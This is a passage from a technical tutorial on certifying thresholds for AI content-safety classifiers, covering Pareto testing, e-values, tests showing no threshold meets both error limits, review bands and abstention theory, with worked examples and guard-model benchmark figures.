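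The procedure also lets the operator choose δ after seeing the data. An operator who finds an e-value of 14.8 for a single threshold can report a failure probability of 1/14.8, or 0.068, instead of 0.1. The guarantee then becomes a limit on an average score. If a wrong certificate at level δ scores 1/δ and any other outcome scores zero, the average is at most 1. Hartog and Lei show that with Holm's procedure on p-values, this average can be infinite when someone picks the smallest level at which anything passes.

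Even with averaging, a long list of thresholds can raise the e-value that a good threshold needs. Suppose ten of the 21 thresholds on a grid have e-values near zero. The average over a good threshold and those ten must still reach 10, so the good threshold's own e-value must reach about 110 instead of 10. A sweep from 0 to 1 always includes many thresholds with e-values near zero, because misses exceed their limit at one end and false alarms exceed theirs at the other.

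Hartog and Lei prove that their e-value procedure certifies at least as much as the corresponding p-value procedure when the p-values are derived from the e-values. When the sample size is fixed and good p-values are available directly, they expect the weaker individual tests to lose more power than better averaging gains. This is true of the running example, where the calibration set is complete and exact binomial p-values exist. E-values suit an operator who labels in batches and wants to stop early, or who expects to keep adding unsafe examples after an inconclusive first test.

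## Systems with several thresholds and Pareto testing

Many safety systems have more than one threshold. A service may run a fast filter before a slower one, use a separate threshold for each kind of harm, or combine the scores of two classifiers. Each candidate is then a pair or triple of thresholds, and there may be thousands of candidates with no obvious order for testing them. Pareto testing, introduced by Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues in 2022, uses part of the calibration set to discard poor combinations and rank the rest, then runs a fixed sequence of tests on the remaining data.

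The method relies on comparing settings. In Farzaneh and Simeone's definition, one setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of settings that no other setting dominates. An operator can ignore any setting off the front, because some other setting is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest.

With one threshold on one score, every point on the ROC curve is on the Pareto front except for ties, so only ties can be discarded. Raising the threshold increases misses and reduces false alarms, so if two thresholds differ on both rates, each is better on one. Ties can occur when, for example, no unsafe calibration example scores between 0.45 and 0.47. Moving the threshold up through that gap removes false alarms without adding a counted miss. With 300 unsafe examples, the front computed from these counts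 therefore contains at most 301 thresholds, one for each possible number of misses. But testing in two fixed sequences from opposite ends of the scale needs no correction for extra thresholds, so removing the ties would not help the operator.

Having several thresholds doesn't guarantee that the front will rule out any candidates. Joshi and colleagues point out that in the problem MultiRisk addresses, every combination of thresholds is on the front. Raising the first threshold sends more outputs to the second score. Keeping the second response as rare as before then requires a higher second threshold, which lets more answers go out unmodified, so one cost always rises when another falls. They conclude that Pareto testing is equivalent to Learn then Test on their problem. The two methods do start from the same list of candidates, since none drops out, but Pareto testing would still learn an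 order and test along it at the full δ, without the Bonferroni correction that their baseline used.

### Where one combination can beat another

Varying two thresholds produces points that fill an area on the ROC plot, rather than the curve a single threshold gives, and only the settings on the upper left edge of that area are worth using. Suppose a system flags an input if either its weapons score or its self-harm score reaches the threshold for that category. Lowering the weapons threshold might catch six more unsafe inputs and add ten false alarms, while lowering the self-harm threshold might catch one more and also add ten false alarms. If the operator counts all misses together, the first change dominates the second.

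If the operator instead sets a separate miss limit for each category, neither change dominates the other, because each is better for its own category. Adding a measure generally enlarges the Pareto front, since a setting that was dominated may be better on the new measure, so fewer settings can be discarded.

A system can also apply one threshold to a weighted average of two classifiers' scores. Each choice of weight gives a different ROC curve, and these curves may cross. The Pareto front follows the highest curve at each false-alarm rate, so the best weight can depend on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

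Putting a lightweight filter before a stronger model adds a third measure, the compute used. Let a be the filter's threshold and b the stronger model's. The system allows inputs that score below a on the filter. It sends the rest to the stronger model, which flags those that score at or above b. The system misses an unsafe input if either score is below its threshold, and it raises a false alarm on a safe input only if both scores reach their thresholds. Compute depends mainly on the share of safe inputs that go to the stronger model, since nearly all traffic is safe.

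Suppose the operator tries three values for each threshold and sets aside 30% of the running example's calibration set (90 unsafe and 900 safe examples) to compare the nine pairs. The counts might be as follows.

| a | b | Misses among 90 | Flags among 900 safe | Safe inputs sent to the stronger model | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 24 | 270 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 11 | 270 | yes |
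| 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 270 | no |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 15 | 135 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 7 | 135 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 135 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 63 | yes, but for one tie |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 63 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 63 | yes |

The pair (0.3, 0.6) is better than both (0.1, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.8). It misses fewer unsafe inputs, raises no more false alarms and sends far less traffic to the stronger model. Money spent on a lenient first threshold is wasted if the second is very strict. The pair (0.3, 0.4) also drops out, but only because it ties with (0.3, 0.6) on counted misses and cost while raising twice as many false alarms. On a larger sample, its lower second threshold would probably catch a few more unsafe inputs and put it back on the Pareto front. Removing these three pairs leaves six.

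Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues give a stricter formula for dominance, which requires an improvement on every measure and would remove only (0.1, 0.8) here. Either version is safe, because a mistake about the front can make the operator miss a good setting but can't lead them to certify a bad one.

### The procedure step by step

1. Split the calibration set into two parts at random, separately for safe and unsafe examples.
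2. On the first part, measure every candidate on all the measures, both those with limits and those to minimise, and keep the front.
3. Still on the first part, compute a p-value for each limit at each remaining setting, take the larger, and order the settings from the smallest result to the largest.
4. On the second part, run fixed-sequence testing in that order at the full level δ, with the larger of the two p-values for each setting, and stop at the first failure.
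5. Among the certified settings, deploy the one that does best on the measures without limits.

The p-values in the third step are used only to order the candidates for testing. They can't certify a candidate, because they come from the same data that was used to choose the candidates. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues use p-values instead of raw error rates because p-values put errors with different limits on one scale, so a miss rate close to a 5% limit can be compared with a false-alarm rate close to a 2% limit.

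In the example, the pair (0.1, 0.6) comes first with an estimated p-value of 0.057, followed by (0.2, 0.6) at 0.17, (0.2, 0.4) at 0.28 and (0.3, 0.6) at 0.53. The last two, (0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.8), have values above 0.9. They are on the front because one has the fewest misses and the other the fewest false alarms, but neither has a realistic chance of meeting both limits. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) criticises Pareto testing for recovering the whole front when the tests use only a small part of it.

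An optional second round of pruning shortens the list by comparing the remaining settings only on the estimated p-value and the measures to minimise. It removes (0.2, 0.4) because (0.2, 0.6) does equally well on those measures and has a smaller p-value. It also removes the two pairs with p-values above 0.9. This leaves the sequence (0.1, 0.6), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.6), where each step improves the measures to minimise but reduces confidence.

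The second part of the data has 210 unsafe and 2,100 safe examples. At δ = 0.1, the exact tests allow six misses and 33 false alarms. Suppose the counts are these:

| Pair | Misses among 210 | Flags among 2,100 safe | Joint p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.6) | 2 | 24 | 0.002 | certified |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 5 | 15 | 0.046 | certified |
| (0.3, 0.6) | 10 | 9 | 0.52 | fails, testing stops |

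The operator deploys (0.2, 0.6), which sends about 15% of safe inputs to the stronger model instead of 30%. In a service with 100,000 inputs a day, that saves about 15,000 calls to the stronger model.

### The guarantee and its price

If Λ̂ is the set of certified settings, Pareto testing guarantees that

P( M(λ) ≤ α₁ and F(λ) ≤ α₂ for every λ in Λ̂ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Pareto testing fixes the list and its order using the first part of the data, so the proof for fixed-sequence testing applies to the second part, just as it does when the starting point comes from separate data. An inaccurate Pareto front or a bad order can end the search early, but it can't raise the chance of a wrong certificate.

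The two parts must be independent. If annotators wrote ten paraphrases of one attack and the split puts some in each part, the first part contains information about the second, and the argument fails. All versions of an attack should go into the same part, although the exact tests still need independent examples within each part.

Whether the split is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. Without it, a Bonferroni correction over the nine pairs would use all 300 unsafe examples and allow six misses. The pair (0.2, 0.6) has seven misses in total, so it would fail, leaving the operator with (0.1, 0.6) at twice the cost.

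On this small grid, the operator can do as well as Pareto testing by running a separate sequence of tests for each filter threshold a and each limit. This works because misses and false alarms move in opposite directions as b changes with a fixed. Three values of a and two limits make six sequences, each at level δ/6, or 0.0167. Seven misses among 300 have a p-value of 0.016, so (0.2, 0.6) passes without splitting the data. With four values of a, the level falls to 0.0125 and the same pair fails. Pareto testing allows six misses among 210 however many pairs the grid contains, so it becomes more attractive as the number of thresholds grows.

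### Randomising between certified settings

The certified settings can also work together. Suppose the system picks one at random for each input, using setting j with probability Δⱼ. Its miss rate is then the weighted average

M = Σ Δⱼ M(λⱼ),

which can't exceed the largest miss rate among those settings. The same holds for false alarms. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting meets both limits at once, and in that case so does every mixture of them. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues prove this as a corollary, and the mixture uses up no more of the failure probability.

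An operator can randomise between certified settings to use an amount of computing power between what those settings require. For example, using (0.1, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.6) half the time each would send about 22.5% of safe inputs to the stronger model, which might suit an operator with a fixed amount of computing power. The corollary requires the choice of setting to be independent of the input, and it assumes that inputs come from the same distribution as in calibration. An attacker who can resubmit a failed attempt gets a new random setting each time and needs to succeed only once, so a system that faces such attackers should always use the same setting for the same text.

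### The 2022 experiments

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues' experiments on faster language models predate today's large systems. They used BERT-base, a text model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Three thresholds controlled how much of its computation to skip. The first removed unimportant words from the input, the second removed unimportant attention heads, and the third let the model answer before the last layer if its confidence was already high enough. The grid had 20, 18 and 18 values for these thresholds, respectively, which gave 6,480 combinations.

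In the running example, a Bonferroni correction over that many settings would allow one miss among 300 unsafe examples.

The five tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), sorting news by topic (AG News), matching questions to answers (QNLI), spotting duplicate questions (QQP) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). In the main experiment, the aim was to minimise computation while limiting the accuracy lost compared with the full model. The limit was set at values from 2.5% to 20%, with δ = 0.1. Pareto testing was compared with two other methods that have guarantees. Split fixed-sequence testing also ordered the settings by estimated p-value, but kept the dominated ones. The graph-based test moved its error budget through the three-dimensional grid.

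Over 50 to 100 random splits, Pareto testing used the least computation on average of the three methods, at every limit and on every task. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues explain that ordering settings by p-value alone ignores differences in computation between settings of similar accuracy. A long run of such settings also creates more chances for a test to fail before the sequence reaches a setting that needs little computation.

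Counting arithmetic operations, a second way to measure computation, shows how much the gain varied. The table gives the average speed-up over ten splits, with accuracy loss limited to 5%.

| Task | Graph-based test | Split fixed sequence | Pareto testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.89 | 2.38 | 3.00 |
| IMDB | 4.45 | 1.99 | 4.82 |
| QNLI | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| QQP | 2.16 | 2.15 | 2.18 |

On film reviews, removing dominated settings more than doubled the speed-up of the split sequence. On duplicate questions it made almost no difference, and at a 2.5% limit the graph-based test did slightly better on both question tasks. The three methods also gave similar results when Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues reversed the problem, limiting computation and minimising the accuracy lost.

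Two further experiments had two limits each. On MNLI, one limit covered the average loss of accuracy and the other, set at 15%, covered the loss in the worst class. The limit on the average determined the result when it was tight, and the worst-class limit did otherwise. Pareto testing again found the settings that needed the least computation, though a simpler variant that solved a series of constrained problems came close. On AG News, the model could also decline to answer, at most 10% of the time, which added a fourth threshold. Pareto testing did best there too, but the split sequence did about as well.

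As the theory predicts, all the methods with guarantees exceeded the accuracy limit less than the permitted 10% of the time, while two methods without a correction for multiple testing exceeded it more often. Both of those methods chose the setting that used the least compute, one from the settings whose measured loss was within the limit and the other from those whose p-value was below δ.

The search does not have to cover the whole grid. On AG News, an off-the-shelf optimiser gave reasonable results after evaluating only 50 combinations, and more evaluations improved them, though the full grid was still better at some limits.

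These experiments are weak evidence of how well Pareto testing would work for a safety classifier. The calibration sets had between 3,400 and 10,000 examples, and no limit applied to a rare class. More importantly, each experiment had a setting that was certain to meet every limit. Where the limits were on accuracy loss or on declining to answer, running the full model met them, because the loss in each class was measured against the full model itself and the full model never declines to answer. Where the limit was on computation, skipping nearly all of it was sure to meet the limit. A safety classifier with limits on both misses and false alarms has no such setting, so the experiments don't show how often the method would find any setting at all.

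### Systems with a safe corner

If one setting is sure to pass, testing can start there, and an operator may not need to learn the order of the tests from data. An example is the two-limit experiment in *Learn then Test*, where the graph-based test broke a limit in exactly the permitted 10% of splits. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One threshold controls which images to reject as unfamiliar, and a second controls how many labels to list for the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues limited false rejections to 5% of ordinary images and lists that omit the true label to 1% of accepted images.

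The grid had 1,001 values for each threshold, or about a million pairs. Rejecting nothing and listing every label satisfies both limits, so the tests can start at that corner of the grid and move towards stricter rejection and shorter lists. Angelopoulos and colleagues designed three ways to do this. The first divides the error budget equally among the rejection thresholds, runs a sequence of tests over list lengths for each, and passes unused budget to the next. The second puts the whole budget on the starting corner and lets it spread outwards through a graph. The third uses δ/2 for a sequence of tests on the rejection threshold and then runs a second sequence for the list length.

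The system correctly rejected more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs. Having a separate setting for each type of error helped. A low-compute filter followed by a stronger model lacks such settings, because each of its thresholds affects both misses and false alarms.

The experiment also shows that an evenly spaced grid can have too few thresholds where the scores lie. All the unfamiliarity scores were between 0.890 and 0.899, so only nine of a thousand evenly spaced thresholds would have fallen among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues rescaled the score by hand and note that they could have set the scale from the training data. An operator can avoid the problem by spacing the candidate values for each threshold according to the scores of training examples, for instance by placing one at every hundredth score in sorted order.

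Xu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, study a search system that first retrieves documents and then ranks them, with a threshold at each stage. They limit two risks: the share of relevant documents that the first stage fails to retrieve, and a loss in the final list that gives more weight to the most relevant documents. They minimise the size of the final list but set no limit on it, so this system also has a safe corner, a pair of thresholds that meets both limits.

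Their high-probability procedure tests each of m retrieval thresholds at level δ/m. For each one that passes, it tests the ranking thresholds in a fixed sequence, again at δ/m. The level need not be divided between the two stages, because the retrieval test acts as the first test in that sequence. An error requires the retrieval test to pass a bad retrieval threshold or, if the retrieval threshold is good, a mistake in the ranking tests. Each retrieval threshold therefore adds at most δ/m to the chance of an error.

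With both limits at 10%, the procedure was conservative on MSLR-Web, a public collection of search results. Over ten runs, the retrieval risk averaged 0.03% and the ranking risk averaged 7.7%. The retrieval risk was so low partly because the ranking stage can't recover a document that the first stage has dropped. The final lists averaged 70 documents, compared with 68 for a two-stage version of conformal risk control. That version has a weaker guarantee, which holds for the second stage only as the sample grows. With a 20% limit on the ranking risk, its ranking risk averaged 20.06%.

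An operator with two safety filters could use the procedure of Xu and colleagues to limit misses. Lowering either threshold never adds misses, so thresholds low enough to flag everything are sure to meet the limit. The procedure would then minimise false alarms instead of list size, without guaranteeing a limit on them. If the operator also wants to limit false alarms, no pair of thresholds is known in advance to meet both limits, and the operator must use other data to find a promising region, as Pareto testing does.

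### Later variants and the errors they leave free

Farzaneh and Simeone show that controlling one measure can leave another above its limit. They tuned a scheduler that shares radio capacity among phones, with a 10 ms limit on the average delay for one class of user and a 12 ms limit for another. When they controlled only the first delay with Learn then Test, the second exceeded its limit in 83% of 100 calibration splits. When they controlled only the second, the first exceeded its limit in 87%. Pareto testing controlled both delays, with no third measure to minimise. The comparison supports setting both limits, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the Pareto front, because neither version of Learn then Test tested both limits together.

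Their own extension, reliability-graph Pareto testing, replaces the single sequence with a graph. An arrow from one setting to another means the first is expected to be more reliable. They build the graph from the first part of the data and any prior opinions about which of two settings is better. Testing starts with the settings expected to be most reliable and moves down level by level. A failure rules out only the settings that depend on the failed one, so testing can continue along other paths, whereas a single sequence would stop.

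They tested it on prompts for a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. The goal was to find the shortest prompt with an error rate of at most 20%. They used 100 candidate prompts and 1,000 examples in each part of the data. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the prior opinions by comparing prompts in pairs. Over 100 splits, using the graph produced shorter certified prompts than either Learn then Test or ordinary Pareto testing.

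The shorter prompts come with a weaker guarantee. Reliability-graph Pareto testing controls the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate, so its guarantee doesn't cover a setting chosen freely from the certified set. Farzaneh and Simeone then deploy the shortest prompt in that set, although they expect short prompts to be the least reliable. Ordinary Pareto testing offers more relevant protection for a safety classifier, because the operator deploys one setting and chooses it for its low cost.

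*Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (Rozenfeld and Laufer Goldshtein, 2026) uses microphones to estimate the directions of several speakers in an echoing room when the number of speakers is unknown. The system finds the strongest peak in a map of likely directions, subtracts that speaker's contribution and looks for the next peak. It stops when the next peak falls below a threshold. With a low threshold, the system finds more of the real speakers but also reports some that don't exist.

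Rozenfeld and Laufer Goldshtein control two risks at once: failing to detect a speaker who is present, and drawing a region that doesn't contain the speaker's true direction. They also minimise the size of the regions and discourage spurious detections, which are this system's false alarms, but they don't guarantee a limit on either.

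## When no threshold meets both limits

Sometimes no single threshold can be certified. If the safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves, the centres must be at least 3.7 standard deviations apart for any threshold to meet limits of 5% on misses and 2% on false alarms. Certification requires a wider gap. When the failure probability is split equally between the two limits, a threshold passes only if it misses at most 8 of 300 unsafe examples (2.7%) and flags at most 47 of 3,000 safe ones (1.6%). A classifier whose centres are exactly 3.7 standard deviations apart has such a threshold in only one or two calibration sets in a hundred. The chance rises to 50% at a distance of about 4.05 and 90% at about 4.25.

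An empty result may therefore mean that no threshold works, or only that the calibration set is too small to prove that one does. With fewer than 59 unsafe examples or fewer than 149 safe ones, the result is empty however good the score is. Loose bounds can also produce an empty result. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) describes a procedure for classifiers that may decline to answer. The procedure returns "INFEASIBLE" when no pair of thresholds on its grid passes, but that label is too strong, because a pair that meets the limits can still fail if the bound is loose. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, a cruder bound certified nothing at low answering rates where the paper's bound certified some settings.

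### A test that no threshold can work

To show that no threshold meets both limits, it is enough to find one threshold t₀ that breaks both. Every higher threshold misses at least as many unsafe inputs as t₀, so it also breaks the limit on misses. Every lower threshold flags at least as many safe inputs, so it also breaks the limit on false alarms.

To show that t₀ breaks both limits, an operator uses the upper tails of the same binomial distributions:

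q₁ = P( Bin(300, 0.05) ≥ number of misses ),

q₂ = P( Bin(3,000, 0.02) ≥ number of flags ).

If the operator fixed t₀ in advance, each test can use the full level of 0.1, which requires at least 21 misses and 71 flags. This is valid because if some threshold met both limits, t₀ would meet at least one of them, and the test for that limit would wrongly reject at most 10% of the time.

An operator who wants to search for t₀ runs each test at 0.05. The search raises the threshold until at least 22 unsafe examples score below it, then counts the safe examples at or above it. If there are 74 or more, the operator concludes that no threshold meets both limits. Suppose this conclusion is wrong and some threshold t′ meets both. If the search stopped at or below t′, t′ has at least 22 misses. If it stopped above t′, t′ has at least 74 false alarms. Because t′ meets both limits, each of these events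 has a probability of at most 0.05.

The table shows possible counts for a weaker classifier than the one in the running example.

| Threshold | Misses among 300 | Flags among 3,000 safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 420 |
| 0.30 | 8 | 270 |
| 0.40 | 14 | 165 |
| 0.50 | 22 | 96 |
| 0.60 | 34 | 47 |
| 0.70 | 55 | 21 |

The search stops at 0.50, where there are 22 misses and 96 flags. The operator can conclude, with a failure probability of at most 0.1, that no threshold on this score meets both limits, including thresholds between the grid points, so more calibration data would not help.

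For bell curves, this test succeeds at least half the time when the centres are less than about 3.4 standard deviations apart. Between 3.4 and 4.05, most likely neither the certification nor the opposite test succeeds, and the operator needs more examples. Having four times as many examples in each class would roughly halve the width of that range.

Bounds that hold at every threshold at once can also serve here, but they are weaker. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds of this kind for any loss between 0 and 1 that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. For ordinary misses and false alarms, the sharpest version would need 37 misses and 128 flags at the same threshold. No threshold in the table comes close, so these bounds would not settle whether any threshold meets both limits.

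### How far current guards are from strict limits

Guard models are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested four open guard models on public safety benchmarks, using about 200 items from each, split evenly between harmful and benign. The averages below cover six benchmarks. Hu excluded a seventh, on everyday moral judgements, from this comparison because guard models aren't meant to make such judgements.

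| Model | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

Each row shows a guard at its native setting, which is a single point on a curve that Hu did not trace. All four guards exceed both limits of the running example, 5% for misses and 2% for false alarms. If a guard's own decision amounts to a cut on its score, no other cut on that score can meet both limits on this mix of items. ShieldGemma's false-alarm rate comes closest to its limit, with about 23 flags among some 600 benign items. A guard with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would flag that many or more about 0.3% of the time.

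If scores for harmful and harmless content follow bell curves of equal width, WildGuard's two error rates put the centres of those curves roughly 2.35 standard deviations apart. Meeting both limits would require 3.7. Under the same assumption, lowering the threshold to cut misses to 5% would raise false alarms to about 24%, and raising it to cut false alarms to 2% would raise misses to about 38%.

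These numbers are a poor forecast for any one service. Researchers wrote some of the benign prompts to provoke false alarms, and ordinary traffic is probably easier. The training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlaps with two of the benchmarks, which may make their results look better than they would on new data. Many of ShieldGemma's misses occur because its policy covers only four kinds of harm, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

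The labels also limit what any classifier can achieve. Hu had two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 of the items. Their agreement scores imply that they disagreed with the benchmark labels on about 5% and 7% of items, respectively. A classifier that matched either model perfectly would have an error rate about as large as the limits here. Before concluding that a score is too weak, an operator should have people recheck the examples it gets wrong.

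### Scores with too few values

A threshold can only separate inputs with different scores. If a guard outputs only 0 and 1, the operator can flag everything, flag nothing or flag the inputs that score 1. Only the last option is useful, so if it breaks either limit, no threshold works. Searching for one threshold that breaks both limits may not detect this, because such a threshold need not exist. When scores take few values, the operator can prove that no threshold works by showing that one candidate flags too many safe inputs and the next one up misses too many unsafe ones.

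*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports nearly this situation in a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The guard's score is the probability it assigns to the verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

We would expect a loss of that size if the operator had to discard flags almost at random. Suppose a guard that outputs only two scores catches 90% of unsafe inputs and flags 10% of safe ones. The operator can reach a 1% false-alarm rate only by ignoring nine flags in ten at random, which cuts recall to 9%. On the ROC plot, this moves the guard along a straight line from its one useful point toward the corner where it flags nothing.

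Na's alternative guard, ResponseGuard, classifies text in one pass without written reasoning. Its scores spread over the whole range, so an operator can adjust the threshold, but the trade-off can still be poor. When ResponseGuard checks answers sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it stops 95.0% of harmful answers before they finish but also interrupts 28.5% of benign ones.

Operators can sometimes recover finer scores from a model that seems to give only verdicts. Hu compared three signals from general-purpose models: the probability of the verdict, the model's stated confidence from 1 to 10, and the agreement among five sampled answers. The probability was best at identifying likely errors for all six models. Storing log-odds instead of rounded probabilities can also preserve differences between scores that would both round to 1. Averaging verdicts over several rounds of reasoning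 would add few new score values for the guard that Na tested, because resampling its reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images.

### Changing a limit after seeing the data

When no threshold passes at 5%, an operator might try 6%, then 7%, and certify the first limit that works. Whether this is valid depends on what else the operator chose from the data.

An operator who fixes a single threshold in advance can compute upper confidence bounds on the miss rate and the false alarm rate, each at level δ/2, and then decide whether they are acceptable. With 12 misses among 300, the bound on the miss rate is 6.4%. This bound holds for any limit the operator chooses, because the limit isn't used to calculate it.

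The guarantee fails when the operator uses the same data to choose both the threshold and the limit. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect using the MS COCO photographs. They picked the threshold that minimised the sum of the counted miss and false-alarm rates, then quoted an upper bound on the miss rate as if they had fixed that threshold beforehand. The true miss rate should have exceeded the bound at most 10% of the time, but over 20,000 repetitions it did so 14% of the time, with either 300 or 500 calibration images.

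Nguyen and colleagues propose a bound that covers all the thresholds the operator might choose. The most practical version, restricted risk resampling, covers only thresholds with a counted miss rate below a ceiling such as 10%. It resamples the calibration data many times to estimate how far the counted curve can differ from the true one, and widens the bound accordingly. The operator may then choose a threshold for any reason and report the bound there as the limit. With 500 images, the extra protection added only about one percentage point on average. But the guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the sample grows. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version that holds at any sample size, but they describe it as quite conservative.

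An operator can cover a small number of alternatives exactly by declaring them in advance. For example, the operator might list three pairs of miss and false-alarm limits: 5% and 2%, 7% and 2%, and 5% and 3%. If each pair gets a third of the failure probability, each of the two sequences runs at 0.0167. That allows seven misses instead of eight under a 5% limit, and 11 instead of 13 under a 7% limit. None of these pairs would work for the weaker classifier in the table, which would need a miss limit of roughly 15% to keep its false alarms within 2%.

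Splitting the data also works. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proposes this for a user who picks a preferred point after looking at an estimated trade-off curve. The operator of a safety classifier could use the first part of the data to negotiate the limits with colleagues, then run the tests on the second.

The operator also has to fix the failure probability in advance, unless the tests use e-values. Farzaneh and Simeone note that e-values let the operator choose it later, with a guarantee that holds in an averaged sense.

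### A review band

An operator who can't relax either limit can let the classifier leave some inputs undecided. A review band uses two thresholds, a and b, with a below b. The system passes inputs that score below a, blocks those at or above b, and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model. Misses are then unsafe inputs that score below a, and false alarms are safe inputs that score at or above b. Because each limit has its own threshold, the system can meet both limits even when no single threshold can.

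The two sequences from opposite ends of the scale are already enough to certify a pair of thresholds. In the table of counts for the weaker classifier, the upward sequence certifies the miss limit up to 0.30, with eight misses, and the downward sequence certifies the false-alarm limit down to 0.60, with 47 flags. These ranges don't overlap, so no single threshold passes. But if the operator sets a = 0.30 and b = 0.60, both limits hold for automatic decisions with probability at least 0.9.

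The cost is the review rate. If π is the share of inputs that are unsafe, it equals

π [M(b) − M(a)] + (1 − π) [F(a) − F(b)].

The band contains 34 − 8 = 26 of the 300 unsafe examples (8.7%) and 270 − 47 = 223 of the 3,000 safe ones (7.4%). The service described earlier, with 100,000 inputs a day, would send about 7,430 safe inputs and nine unsafe ones to review daily. It would automatically block about 1,570 safe inputs and 89 unsafe ones, and let three unsafe inputs pass.

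That is about fifteen times what a team could handle at 500 reviews a day. The band also saves no work if people already review every flag, because they would have to read everything above 0.30 either way. It is useful when blocking a harmless input does more damage than delaying it, or when the reviewer is a stronger model that costs much less than a person.

Much of the review load in this example comes from sampling error. If the counted rates were the true ones, the operator could set threshold a just above 0.40, where misses reach 5%, and threshold b between 0.50 and 0.60, where false alarms reach 2%. Only about 3% of safe inputs would go to review. A larger calibration set can greatly reduce the review load, but it could never make a single threshold meet both limits.

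The certificate covers only the decisions the system makes without a reviewer. If reviewers wrongly pass one in five of the unsafe inputs they see, the counted miss rate rises from 2.7% to 4.4%, and the true rate could exceed 5% even when the certificate is correct. If the reviewer is a stronger model, the operator can avoid this gap by running that model on the calibration examples in the band and counting the whole system's errors.

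Review also helps less when a model is confidently wrong. Hu removed the half of the items on which each general-purpose model was least confident and measured the error on the rest. The error fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items. In Na's same test of ResponseGuard, it fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. These figures combine misses and false alarms on test sets with far more harmful content than ordinary traffic, so they can't be compared with separate limits on each. The removed items also came from a band centred on a score of one half. A model that misses as much as OLMo needs a review band that extends much lower, since it gives many harmful items a confidently safe score.

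### What the theory of abstention proves

Statisticians call an input left for review an abstention or an indecision. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) works out which inputs to leave undecided when the distributions are known. To minimise the overall error for a given amount of review, the best rule is to review the inputs whose probability of being unsafe is closest to one half. With separate targets for the two errors, the best rule is to review the inputs whose probability falls between two cutoffs, and this band need not be centred on one half. So if the score ranks inputs in the same order as their true probability of being unsafe, no more complicated rule can do better than a review band.

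They also prove that the lowest achievable error never rises as the amount of review increases, and that it changes without jumps, so for any target above the limiting error there is a smallest amount of review that meets it exactly. Another result covers two equally common classes with bell-shaped scores and an error target that shrinks towards zero. It depends on c, the distance between the classes' centres as a fraction of the distance the target would require without review. As the target shrinks, the share of inputs that needs review approaches zero if c is more than one half and 100% if c is less than one half.

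This describes a limiting case and is of little use for targets like those here. For example, with centres 3.3 standard deviations apart, deciding every input gives an error of about 5%. Reducing the error to 1% of decided inputs requires reviewing about 18% of all inputs, which is far from either extreme, even though c is slightly above one half.

Ndaoud and colleagues count errors only among the inputs that the system decides. For the weaker classifier, their miss rate is 8 out of 274 (2.9%) instead of 8 out of 300 (2.7%). The gap between the two rates is small here but grows as the band widens. They also give algorithms for setting the two cutoffs from data, but say these have no guarantee for a finite sample.

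Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, study how much data is needed to learn a rule that sends close to the fewest possible inputs to review. They count errors among all the inputs in each class, as the running example does. Their method learns one region for each class and abstains where the regions overlap. They prove that the best learner's excess review rate, compared with the best rule in a given family, shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the family is. Four times as much data therefore roughly halves the excess. They also prove that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case.

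Their upper bound applies to a learned rule that may exceed each error limit by a small slack, which matters for certification. This slack also shrinks as the data grow. Kalan and colleagues show that some slack is unavoidable. They construct a case in which any rule that keeps both errors strictly below their limits must abstain on every input, although a rule exactly at the limits would never abstain. Randomisation removes the slack on average. With a small probability, the system accepts every input as a possible member of a class, which makes errors on that class impossible and offsets the excess the rest of the time. However, an operator who makes this random choice once and deploys the result may still have a rule that breaks a limit.

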